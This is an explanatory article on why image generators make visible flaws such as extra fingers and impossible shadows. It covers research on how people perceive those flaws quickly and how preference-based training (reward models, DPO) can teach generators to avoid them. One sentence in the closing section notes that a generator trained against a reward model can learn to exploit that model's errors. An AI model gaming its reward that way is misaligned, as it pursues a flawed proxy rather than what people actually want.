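# Training generative models to avoid flaws that people recognize at a glance but cannot define

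## What are these failures, and why do written rules not catch them?

An image generator is a model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. A video generator turns a prompt into a video. Well-known image generators include Midjourney, OpenAI's GPT-Image series and Google's Nano Banana. At their best, they produce convincing photographs of people who never existed, but they also make visible mistakes, called artifacts, that no camera makes.

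*How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024), a guide to spotting generated pictures, collects many of these failures. One picture shows a hand with extra fingers holding a slice of pizza. Another shows a doctor whose face has all its features, but the irises have faded almost to nothing and the gaze is hollow. In a third, a man in a short-sleeved shirt has long sleeves in his reflection. A viewer who looks at the hand, the eyes or the reflection can see that something is wrong and can usually say what, but it has been much harder to write a test that would also catch the next bad picture.

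The guide draws on 138 pictures that the team generated with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe's Firefly, 9 pictures from social media and 42 real photographs. It sorts the failures into five kinds.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Cases in the guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anatomical | Hands, eyes, teeth, limbs, bodies that merge | A couple whose fingers run together; a leg that belongs to nobody |
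| Stylistic | Texture and finish | Waxy skin; windswept hair in a still scene |
| Functional | Objects that could not work, unreadable text | A racket with a detached handle; a guitar whose number of strings changes along the neck |
| Physical | Shadows, reflections, perspective | A three-legged figure reflected in a puddle |
| Sociocultural | Things people would not do or wear | Bathing suits at a funeral |

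Other researchers have grouped these failures differently. Borji (2024), in *Qualitative Failures of Image Generation Models and Their Application in Detecting Deepfakes*, has separate classes for geometry and for text, noise and fine detail, and none for style. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SalArt-VQA*, sort failures by what a viewer has to inspect: the number of small parts, the way parts join, the shape of a single part, the plan of a whole body, or the plausibility of the scene. They count a sixth finger as a counting error and a third arm as an anatomical one, while Kamali's group files both under anatomy. *SalArt-VQA* also has a category for pictures that fit nowhere else. All of these lists group failures that researchers found in existing pictures, so a new generator could produce one that belongs to no group.

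### What the training loss measures

Most current generators are diffusion or flow-matching models, and the way engineers train them partly explains these failures. To train a flow-matching model, engineers blend a real picture $x_1$ from the training set with random noise $x_0$ of the same size. The blend is $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $t$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all picture). The network receives the blend and the caption, and predicts the change that leads from the noise to the picture, $x_1 - x_0$. Engineers adjust the network's weights to reduce the prediction error, and repeat the process a very large number of times with different pictures, noise and values of $t$. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and follows the network's predictions in small steps. Diffusion models use a different blending schedule and a different target, but otherwise work the same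 way.

The measure of the miss is the loss. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, give a form that covers both families. With the flow-matching target filled in, it reads:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, w(t)\, \lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and the double bars mean: square the error at every point of the picture and add it all up. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pictures, noise and values of $t$. The weight $w(t)$ depends only on how much noise is in the blend, and is often just 1. Nothing in the formula depends on where in the picture an error sits, or on whether anyone would notice it. So a hand that fills 1% of the picture supplies about 1% of the error. (That is a rough figure, since some regions are harder to predict than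 others. Many generators also work on a compressed version of the picture, but the compression keeps the layout, so the same arithmetic applies.)

Defects are often smaller than a hand. In *Diagnose-to-Generate*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set of generated images in which annotators had drawn 3,064 boxes around malformed parts. The median box covers about 1,224 pixels, which would be 0.12% of a 1,024 by 1,024 image.

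A network that predicted perfectly would draw hands as they appear in the training photographs, and very few of those have six fingers, so the loss does not reward six fingers. But real networks make errors, and the loss determines how much each error counts. Slightly improving the foliage across half the picture can lower the total loss more than getting a fingertip right. This training also never includes a judgement on a finished picture that the network has made.

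The training photographs also make hands difficult to learn. A spokesperson for Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said in 2023 that people in the training images show their hands less than their faces, and that the hands are small when they do appear. PetaPixel repeated this explanation, and in the same article Amelia Winger-Bearskin, a professor of AI and the arts, added that hands are usually holding something. If fabric covers half of a thumb, the training image shows only the other half.

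### Trying to write the rule

If the loss gives hands no special weight, the obvious remedy is to check the finished picture against a list of rules. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes a model for generating and editing images, includes such a list. It requires a visible hand to have "exactly five distinct fingers", the eyes to be symmetrically placed with matched pupils, and a body to have two arms and two legs.

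Read literally, a rule that every hand must show five fingers rejects some correct images. A hand around a mug may show three or four, a hand seen edge-on may show one, and some people have lost a finger or were born with six. The rule would also accept five fingers with melted knuckles. That is presumably why the checklist also requires "plausible" knuckles and finger lengths, but a judge can apply that word only if they already know what a hand looks like.

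Li, Shi and colleagues tried writing the exceptions into their rules. They instructed an automated judge, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, to flag six or more fingers outright, but to excuse missing fingers that an object, a fist, another body part or the camera angle could be hiding. With all these exceptions, the judge was left to flag a hand only when its structure was "clearly incomplete". Such instructions have some value, and the judge matched human verdicts in 82% of cases across the full evaluation. But they only specify where to look and what to excuse, so the judge's ability to recognize a flaw has to come from somewhere else.

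Even plain counting takes some of that competence. In *CDH-Bench* (2026), a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, was asked what was unusual about a pair of hands with an extra finger. It repeatedly listed thumb, index, middle, ring and pinky, reached five, expressed doubt about the result and started again. The rule "five fingers" did not help, because the model was reciting it instead of looking at the image.

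Limits on joint angles run into contortionists. A back folded double is wrong in a picture of a commuter and right in a picture of a circus act, and limits loose enough for the circus act will let through a good many broken commuters. The angles also have to come from a flat picture, in which an arm that points at the camera looks like a stump. (Some projects use the confidence of a pose detector, a program that locates joints, as a stand-in for anatomy.)

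Rules requiring symmetry can reject real faces. Borji's examples of badly generated eyes include a photograph of a real patient with an irregular pupil, a warning sign of an eye disease. Borji also points out that eyes looking in different directions, a common fault in generated faces, occur in people with strabismus. The 2026 *Mage-Flow* checklist would fail both and, read strictly, would fail anyone in profile. A checklist from the same year by Li, Shi and colleagues tells the judge to accept asymmetric pupils unless the eye itself is visibly malformed.

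Mirrors and shadows are a different case because the rules for them are known. The laws of optics determine exactly what a mirror must show, but to apply them, a checker must first work out from one flat picture where the mirror, the subject and the camera are. Simplified versions of these laws are easy to get wrong. The guide by Kamali's group says that shadows cast by the sun should be parallel. That is true on level ground, but in a photograph, perspective makes parallel lines converge.

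What counts as a flaw also depends on the kind of picture. Borji reproduces a market scene painted by Camille Pissarro in 1902, with smudges for faces and many details wrong or absent. Those faces would be artifacts in an image meant to pass as a photograph.

### In what sense people cannot specify the flaw

People can easily confuse three abilities: recognizing that a picture is wrong, naming its flaw, and stating a general rule that sorts new pictures.

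People are very good at the first two when the flaw is prominent. Zhang and colleagues gave three raters multiple-choice questions about 475 flawed images: whether there was an artifact, which part of the scene contained it, which box enclosed it and which description fitted it. The raters got all four right every time. On 356 real photographs, where the correct answer was that nothing was wrong, they scored 99.5%. The researchers made the test easier by keeping only images with one clear flaw that they could describe unambiguously, and by asking raters to pick a description rather than write one. Even so, the raters could identify what was wrong in each flawed image.

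To say that people cannot specify the flaw means only that they cannot state a general rule for it. After sorting the pictures, Kamali and colleagues warn that there is "no strict definition of an anatomical implausibility".

Developers can try to work around the missing definition by training on judgements of individual pictures. They do this in post-training, which further trains an existing generator to change what it tends to produce. The judgements can come from people who compare two pictures made from the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers either train the generator directly on those choices or use them to build a reward model, which predicts what people would choose, and then use its scores to train the generator. Judgements can also come from a classifier, which learns from flawed pictures marked by annotators to detect whether a new picture has an artifact, and sometimes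 where. A third source is a perceptual metric, which is calculated from a neural network's internal features and is meant to measure similarity or realism as people see it. VLMs increasingly do the comparing and marking that people used to do.

### Generators in late 2026

Reviewers of the leading image generators have mostly stopped complaining about malformed fingers. Vargas (2026), in *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, tried products from Meta, Google and OpenAI in July and found the obvious failures fading and the new flaws "harder to laugh off". Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, reports a September test by thirteen production professionals and says that broken anatomy and gibberish text are "becoming less common" in the leading models. Rebules's publisher, Everypixel, sells AI images, so this report is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Vargas's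 account.

Researchers report far higher failure rates, partly because they pick hard prompts and partly because they tend to study older models that anyone can download. Li, Shi and colleagues wrote 500 prompts full of gestures, gripped objects and full-body poses. Human raters found anatomical errors in 45.2% of the pictures from FLUX.1-dev, an open model from 2024, and in 97.5% of those from SDXL, an open model from 2023. The prompts mattered about as much as the model. On 1,250 descriptions from an existing collection, covering subjects such as dance, acrobatics and film, the automated judge flagged errors in 22.3% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures, compared with 41.7% on the harder set.

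Li, Gao and colleagues also required the difficult body part to stay in view. On their prompts about people, 46% of pictures from FLUX.1-dev, 39% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 45% from OpenAI's GPT-image-1 were free of structural defects. GPT-image-1, a commercial product, did about as well as the open models, but the test did not include the three successors OpenAI has since released.

Commercial generators also still make mistakes in crowded scenes. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had participants inspect 600 pictures from Midjourney, Google's Imagen and FLUX, made from prompts with several interacting people or objects. About half of the pictures were of people or hands and half were of objects or scenes, but only 18 of the first group had no defects, compared with 136 of the second. To find artifacts, Zhang and colleagues favored scenes where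 bodies are partly hidden, lean on something, cross, touch or appear in a mirror.

Physical consistency is weak across models. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested more than twenty models in the autumn on 801 prompts chosen to be as hard as possible, such as a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A picture earns the strict score only if it meets every hard requirement. On the physics prompts, Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 13.8 out of 100, Nano Banana Pro 13.1, the open model FLUX.2 dev 10.0 and GPT-Image-2.5 8.1. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a program to draw each scene, scored 25.6, though its pictures were less pleasing. These scores measure how often a model can satisfy a demanding request, not how often an ordinary picture contains something impossible.

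On less extreme prompts, *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) found that garbled text and broken geometry were the two most common unprompted errors for every model tested, including the strongest.

Some improvements have replaced one kind of flaw with another. In the study by Hu, Zhao and colleagues, Imagen produced the most defect-free pictures, nearly 70, yet participants marked half of its output as wrong overall, often because it looked computer-generated. Midjourney's pictures looked more real but more often had a bad detail. The complaint in TechRadar's *‘The noise patterns are awful’* is about the grain of pictures made by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5, a flaw that can't be found by counting fingers and has no obvious area to mark with a box.

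## How quickly do people see them, and how much can they say about them?

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on telling generated pictures from photographs, which ran on a public website in 2024. Visitors saw one picture at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. About 50,000 people gave about 750,000 answers. After a visitor's first five pictures, the site randomly showed each new one for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or with no time limit.

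With one second to look, people classified 72% of the generated pictures correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. That rose to 77% at five seconds, 80% at ten and 82% at twenty. On real photographs they also started at 72% but levelled off at 77%, probably because a photograph seldom contains anything that proves it is real. (These figures come from the main phase of the experiment, with 539,749 answers.)

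About two thirds of the advantage over guessing was already there after one second. How much the extra time helped depended on the picture. For example, 27% of viewers recognized one picture as generated after one second, and 70% did after twenty. The share of generated pictures on which people did no better than guessing fell from 43% at one second to 17% at twenty.

These results exclude the most obvious flaws. The team chose its 450 generated pictures from more than 3,000 because they did not look generated at first glance. It then dropped every picture that more than 90% of people classified correctly, which removed another 68 generated pictures and 4 photographs. A picture of a man with three arms would probably have been excluded at the first step and certainly at the second. One second is presumably enough to notice such flaws, but we can't get a figure for this from the experiment.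 Viewers were also asked whether a picture was generated, not whether it had a flaw, so they could answer correctly because the skin looked glossy without noticing a malformed hand.

To compare kinds of flaw, the researchers labelled only the 218 pictures that fewer than 80% of people had classified correctly, so the accuracies below are lower still. Visitors also left 34,675 optional comments explaining why they thought a picture was generated, which the team sorted with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model.

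| Kind of flaw | Correct after 1 second | Correct after 5 seconds | Labelled pictures that have it | Comments that mention it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anatomical | 59% | 63% | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | 60% | 63% | 39% | 30% |
| Functional | 55% | 60% | 59% | 21% |
| Physical | too few pictures | too few pictures | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | too few pictures | too few pictures | 6% | 4% |

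Viewers needed the most time to spot functional flaws, such as slack strings on a tennis racket or a backpack strap that melts into a jacket. Their accuracy on those pictures improved by 18% when viewing time went from one second to unlimited, compared with 11% for anatomical and stylistic flaws. Functional flaws are often away from the main subject, and viewers have to know how the object works to recognize them.

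Functional flaws were the most common kind in the labelled pictures, yet people mentioned them in only a fifth of their comments. The comparison is rough, because people probably commented on easier pictures too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people mention problems with bodies first. Many comments were quite specific, such as "Skin too smooth, depth of field shallow" and "Group looks pasted onto background." Others gave only an overall verdict, or described unease at a person who looked almost human. Even a specific comment doesn't prove that the flaw it names was what made the person suspicious.

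### A glance at a mammogram

Radiology provides the best evidence on whether people can sense that a picture is wrong before they know where the problem is. Psychologists use the word "gist" for what a viewer takes in from a very brief look. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* gives the example of someone who is quite sure that a scene contains an animal, but not sure which animal it is or where. Radiologists seem to sense disease in a similar way. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes an early experiment by Kundel and Nodine in which experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of abnormalities in chest X-rays that they saw for a fifth of a second.

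In *The Gist of the Abnormal*, Evans and colleagues (2013) tested whether people could recognize abnormal mammograms (breast X-rays) at a glance. They measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which is how well a person tells two kinds of picture apart, regardless of which answer they tend to favor. A score of zero means guessing, and radiologists with unlimited time score about 2.5 to 3. After seeing a mammogram for a quarter of a second, radiologists scored about 0.7, while untrained viewers did no better than guessing. The researchers then showed radiologists mammograms for half a second and asked them to click where the abnormality had been on a blank outline of the breast. The radiologists could still tell that something was wrong, but they clicked on the right place no more often than chance.

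In a later experiment, the same group showed radiologists only the healthy breast of women who had cancer in the other one. The radiologists still scored 0.59. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) also included mammograms from women who developed cancer only later. After seeing each image for half a second, 23 readers did slightly better than chance even on those. Given one such mammogram and one from a woman who stayed healthy, the median reader would rate the first as more suspicious about 55% of the time, compared with 81% for visible cancers.

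Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, doubted that radiologists detect a lump without knowing where it is. They showed twelve expert readers mammograms with one lump or none, each for a quarter of a second. When the readers correctly reported a lump, they clicked on it about 35% of the time in fatty breasts, where lumps stand out, and 11% of the time in dense ones. Random clicks would have hit it 4.4% of the time.

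Many of the misses were also close. When the researchers accepted clicks within 27 mm of the lump's edge, the figure for dense breasts rose to 20%, compared with 9% by chance. They raised the further problem of lucky guessing. A reader who sees nothing will sometimes say "abnormal", be right, and then click at random, which looks exactly like detection without location in the data. On the difficult pictures, Carrigan and colleagues found no more such cases than guessing would produce.

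The two groups used different material, though. The mammograms in the 2013 experiment included "architectural distortions", where the tissue looks pulled out of shape but there is no lump. It makes sense that people can point to a lump but struggle to point to texture that looks generally wrong. Lucky glimpses of a lump also can't explain the results from healthy breasts. Most likely, a glance gives some information about where a fault is if it is confined to one spot, and experts also pick up something spread across the whole picture. Generated pictures have both localized faults, such as a sixth finger, and more diffuse ones, such as waxy skin or bad grain.

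An experiment in which radiologists were not looking for disease gives some support to the part about location. Carrigan, Curby and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, flashed a chest X-ray for a fifth of a second and then asked people to press a key when a faint gray dot appeared. Radiologists were about 6 milliseconds faster when the dot was on the same side as a nodule (a small growth in the lung), a tiny effect that untrained people did not show.

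A single first impression is not very reliable. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, had 39 readers rate the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart, after half a second each. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings match perfectly and about 0 when they have nothing in common. Between readers it was 0.31. Even between a typical reader's own first and second ratings it was only 0.52. But when the researchers averaged all 39 readers, the averages from the two rounds agreed at 0.96. So the pictures do contain something that experts respond to, and each expert picks it up with a lot of noise. Anyone who collects snap judgements on subtle flaws should expect to need many per picture. (For a plain sixth finger, a few will do.)

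Experts learn this ability by looking at images. Untrained viewers performed at chance in the 2013 experiment. In the 2019 experiment, they scored a d′ of 0.26 at spotting nodules, compared with 0.74 for radiologists, and they had already seen the same X-rays in earlier tasks. But the training need not take years. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, twenty people with no medical background practiced briefly on images of tissue and could then detect abnormal ones above chance in half a second. Nearly everyone has had a lifetime of practice looking at hands and faces.

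A computer may be able to learn what an expert responds to even if the expert can't state it. In *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 4,191 mammograms, each shown for half a second, from 13 readers who had done well in an earlier experiment. They averaged the ratings and kept the most suspicious quarter and the least suspicious quarter. They then trained a classifier on 130 measurements of each picture's brightness and texture, such as how widely the brightness varies and how neighboring pixels relate. Given one picture from each group, the classifier would pick the more suspicious one about 79% of the time.

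That result is decent, and nobody had to ask the readers for a rule. The test was easier than real use because it left out the middle half of the pictures, where the readers' impressions were neither strong nor weak. The classifier did worst, at 69%, on mammograms with cancer. Perhaps the readers were responding to the tumor itself, which measurements taken over the whole breast would mostly miss.

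### Faces that are almost right

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to a robot or doll as it becomes more human-like, but suddenly find it repellent when it is almost human. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley. *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* reports that seeing the stimulus for a twentieth of a second is enough to produce the reaction.

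Psychologists have not settled why the uncanny valley happens, or how regularly. One explanation, set out in *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley*, is that a face on the border between human and non-human fits neither category well, and the competition between the two is unpleasant. Another is a mismatch between human-looking and artificial-looking features, such as realistic skin around doll-like eyes. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, found inconsistent evidence for the valley itself and some support for mismatch as one cause. Other researchers have suggested that an odd face looks diseased, or that people are disturbed to sense a mind in a machine.

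In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) tested nine types of theory by having 136 people rate ten classes of pictures for eeriness and coldness. Configural processing, the idea that people read a face from the arrangement of its parts as well as from the parts themselves, correctly predicted eight of nine significant effects. (In a well-known illusion that demonstrates this processing, a portrait whose eyes and mouth have been flipped looks nearly normal upside down but grotesque upright.) But a theory based on plain atypicality also predicted eight, once the researchers added that the effect grows as the thing looks more human, and threat avoidance predicted seven. The results therefore don't show which of these theories is right. If arrangement does matter, it would help explain why people struggle to say what is wrong with an uncanny face, because each part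 may look fine on its own.

Several groups have looked for the reaction using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Schindler and colleagues (2017) showed people faces at six levels of realism, from cartoon to photograph. A brain response that peaks about 170 milliseconds after a face appears was strongest for the most abstract and the most realistic faces, and weaker in between. Chen, Stephani and colleagues (2024), in *Realness of face images can be decoded from non-linear modulation*, found a similar U-shape in recordings from ten people who watched faces flash five times a second. They could also tell from the recordings which of two very similar levels of realism a person was looking at. Both curves loosely resemble Mori's, but he put the valley just short of fully human, while the brain responses were weakest at medium levels of cartooning.

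In *Are You for Real?*, Moshel and colleagues (2022) recorded people's EEG as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. The researchers could reliably tell from the recordings which kind of face a person was seeing, yet the viewers' own answers were close to chance as a group, partly because people tended to call real faces fake and fake ones real. Viewers can evidently register a difference and still misinterpret it.

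Whether people can tell generated faces from real ones depends on the faces. Nightingale and Farid (2022) showed 315 people 128 faces, some real and some generated by StyleGAN2, and their average accuracy was 48.2%. A second group, which received some training and feedback after every answer, reached 59% but did not improve during the session. Another group rated the generated faces as 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, extended the accuracy finding to faces that the viewer already knows.

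People did slightly better in the most recent study, *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026). Its 54 participants saw faces cropped to a gray oval without hair or ears, and they classified about 65% of each kind correctly. However, the real faces all came from one research database and the generated ones from one website, and the generated faces were noticeably more attractive on average. Participants may have learned to tell those two collections apart, which is easier than telling real faces from generated ones in general.

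Sulimani and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. Two thirds mentioned skin and texture, 37% mentioned particular features and 35% symmetry or spacing. But 44% cited gut feeling or an emotional reaction, alone or with other cues. People's confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy.

For someone training a generator, a face that nobody can tell from a photograph is a success, but problems arise when a picture contains a real error that people can't see.

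### Shadows and reflections

The laws of optics also let people check shadows and reflections with a ruler, if the picture has enough matching points. In a scene lit by one lamp or by the sun, a straight line from any point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads to the light, so all such lines in the picture must meet at one point. Lines that join objects to their images in a flat mirror must also meet at one point. The rule is easy to state but people are bad at applying it by eye, which is nearly the opposite of the situation with faces.

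Nightingale, Wade and colleagues ran seven experiments with computer-made street scenes for *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (2019). In the first, they altered some scenes by replacing one lamppost's shadow with the one it would cast if the sun were in a different place. They pointed out the lamppost, asked whether its shadow fitted the others, and gave people as long as they liked to answer. People were right 61% of the time overall, but caught only 46% of the impossible shadows.

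Other volunteers had to fix the shadow themselves. When they could rotate it freely, only about half got within 10 degrees of the correct position, and letting them resize it did not help. When they chose from eleven versions of the scene, each with the lamppost's shadow in a different position, they picked the correct one 25% of the time, compared with 9% by chance.

Reflections were harder at first. In the fourth scenario, the researchers moved the reflection of a street sign along a mirrored building front, and accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. When they changed the viewpoint so that the lines met closer to the middle of the picture, and also moved the reflection further, accuracy rose to 73%. With the new viewpoint but the original, smaller shift, it was 62%. So people can see these errors, but only when the errors are large or the geometry is easy to read.

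Farid and Bravo found the same pattern earlier with simple geometric objects. People spotted the fault almost every time when shadows ran in opposite directions, but were close to chance when the shadows came from two lights on the same side of the room. A generator can make both mistakes, and training it on people's judgements will correct mainly the first.

*Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) tested people on real photographs, some of them edited by smoothing skin, adding or removing objects, bending buildings or changing shadows. People correctly classified 66% of the photographs as edited or original. They noticed physically impossible edits more often than plausible ones, but they were no better at locating an altered shadow than an airbrushed face. Some evidently sensed that something was wrong with a photograph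 without working out what it was.

In a second experiment, with new photographs, the researchers made everyone guess where the edit was, including people who thought there was none. People now chose the right region 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. They were right about whether the photograph had been edited only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking people to point to an edit may therefore reveal more than asking them whether there is one. The researchers had not expected this result and had no firm explanation for it.

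### Does giving reasons spoil the judgement?

If people can recognize more than they can explain, asking them to explain might make them worse at recognizing. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) reported this effect in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*. Volunteers watched a video of a bank robbery. Later, some wrote a description of the robber while others did an unrelated task, then everyone tried to pick the robber out of a line-up. Those who had written a description were about 25 percentage points less likely to succeed.

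Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in many laboratories, with the methods and analysis fixed in advance. The loss was only 4 points when people described the robber straight after the video, but 16 when they did so twenty minutes later, shortly before the line-up. The effect is real, but smaller than the original figure and very sensitive to timing.

*Thinking Too Much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) tested preferences instead of memory. Students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters (a correlation of 0.55), but those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam barely agreed with them (0.11). Wilson and Schooler proposed that people who must give reasons choose ones that are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinions to fit.

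Neither experiment closely matches judging a generated picture. People described the robber from memory, whereas a picture can stay on the screen, and nothing about jam is as clear-cut as the number of fingers on a hand. Asking for reasons is probably harmless when the flaw is obvious, and Zhang and colleagues' raters picked the correct description every time. Harm is more plausible when a face looks slightly wrong or a picture has the wrong grain. People who had to justify those choices might start to favor flaws they can name, and the comments on Kamali's website already lean toward such flaws.

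The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, meaning that a person can use it but can't fully put it into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example was that most people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others without being able to say how.

Polanyi also considered a method police had begun to use with witnesses who could not describe a face. A witness could put together a reasonable likeness by choosing from a large collection of pictured noses, mouths and other features. The witness communicated much of what they knew through these choices, but still couldn't say how they matched the pictured nose to the one they remembered.

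## Can people's choices between images teach a generator to avoid them?

Polanyi's witnesses chose between pictures to convey a face they couldn't describe. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a machine in much the same way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Such robots usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries movements, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get a higher one. But it wasn't clear how to write a formula that would reward a backflip.

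The researchers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on those predictions. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and do another.

The researchers made those choices themselves and judged the result by eye. They got firmer evidence from eight simulated robot tasks that already had a written reward. They hid the reward from the robot and trained it on about 700 choices, mostly made by hired contractors. This worked nearly as well as training on the reward itself.

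When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. A program playing Pong, the table-tennis video game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on forever. Developers of image generators often collect their comparisons once, from whatever models exist at the time, so a newer generator can make mistakes that don't appear in those comparisons.

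The reward model must also be able to represent what people are judging. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a robot of the same type that learned double backflips from 300 choices. It failed when the reward model scored each moment separately, because a single moment doesn't show how many times the robot has turned.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Christiano's group used comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than scores. Someone who gives 7 out of 10 to a picture with a slightly odd hand has to remember what a 7 meant two hundred pictures later, and the next rater may use the scale differently. People can choose between two pictures without a scale or words, which also avoids the possible harm from making them give reasons. The contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair.

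Comparisons were sometimes easier to learn from as well. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons worked much better than one that learned from exact scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither kind of reward model was consistently better.

However, each choice carries very little information. If both pictures show a six-fingered hand, the preferred one still has that flaw. If only one does, the label doesn't record that the hand was the reason for the choice.

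### Turning choices into a score

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each picture a score $r$ and uses the scores to predict how often people will choose picture A over picture B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two pictures have equal scores, each wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle.

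Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A score can therefore show how a picture compares with others, but it can't by itself show whether the picture is free of defects.

To train the reward model, engineers show it the prompt $c$, the winner $x_w$ and the loser $x_l$ of each pair, and adjust its weights to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(c, x_w) - r(c, x_l)\big)\right]$$

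Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, as above. If the model puts the winner ahead by 1, the loss on that pair is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, compared with 1.31 if it puts the winner behind by 1.

People occasionally click on the wrong picture even when the difference is obvious. If the model scored the right picture 5 points higher, one such mistake would produce a loss of 5.0 and shift the model's scores sharply in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would reduce the loss in this example to 2.9.

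A malformed fingertip hardly affects the loss used in a generator's initial training, because it covers so little of the picture. But if it makes someone reject the picture, it determines the whole label. The reward model still has to learn from many pairs that fingertips matter. If the preferred images also tend to have warmer light, it will learn to reward warm light.

### Three ways to use the choices

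The simplest use of the reward model is best-of-N selection. The generator makes N pictures from different random noise, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The generator doesn't change, and every request takes about N times as much computation.

Selection can only find a good picture if the generator has made one. On the hard prompts that Li, Shi and colleagues wrote, FLUX.1-dev got anatomy wrong in 45.2% of pictures and SDXL in 97.5%. Imagine a perfect judge choosing from ten pictures, with errors striking each one independently. All ten FLUX.1-dev pictures would be bad only 0.04% of the time, but all ten SDXL pictures would be bad 78% of the time. (Some prompts are harder than others, so the real figures would be worse.)

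Developers can instead train the generator to produce images that the reward model scores higher. Some use reinforcement learning, as with the robot, and treat each denoising step as one action in a sequence. Others calculate how to change the generator's weights to raise the score, which is possible because the reward model is itself a neural network. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists three methods of the second kind: ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp. They differ mainly in how many denoising steps they correct at once.

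*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model to score pictures at each stage of a 40-step generation process. All the scores were low before step 15, and they separated good pictures from bad ones only after about step 30. The paper therefore introduced ReFL, a training method that runs the generator to a random point in the last ten steps, has it jump straight to a finished picture, and uses the score to correct that one step. ReFL also mixes in ordinary training on real pictures to limit overfitting.

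*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes reinforcement learning against a reward model as unstable and computationally intensive, partly because every update needs newly generated outputs. The reward model also only approximates what people want, so the generator can learn to exploit the errors in that approximation.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model. It starts from the usual goal, which is to earn a high reward without straying too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before this training. As *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) sets out, the ideal generator for that goal has a simple link to the reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, a picture's reward is

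$$r(x, c) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the ideal generator and the reference model produce picture $x$. A picture has a high reward if the ideal generator makes it more often than the original did. Engineers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the prompt term cancels because only the gap counts. They can then train the generator on the choices directly.

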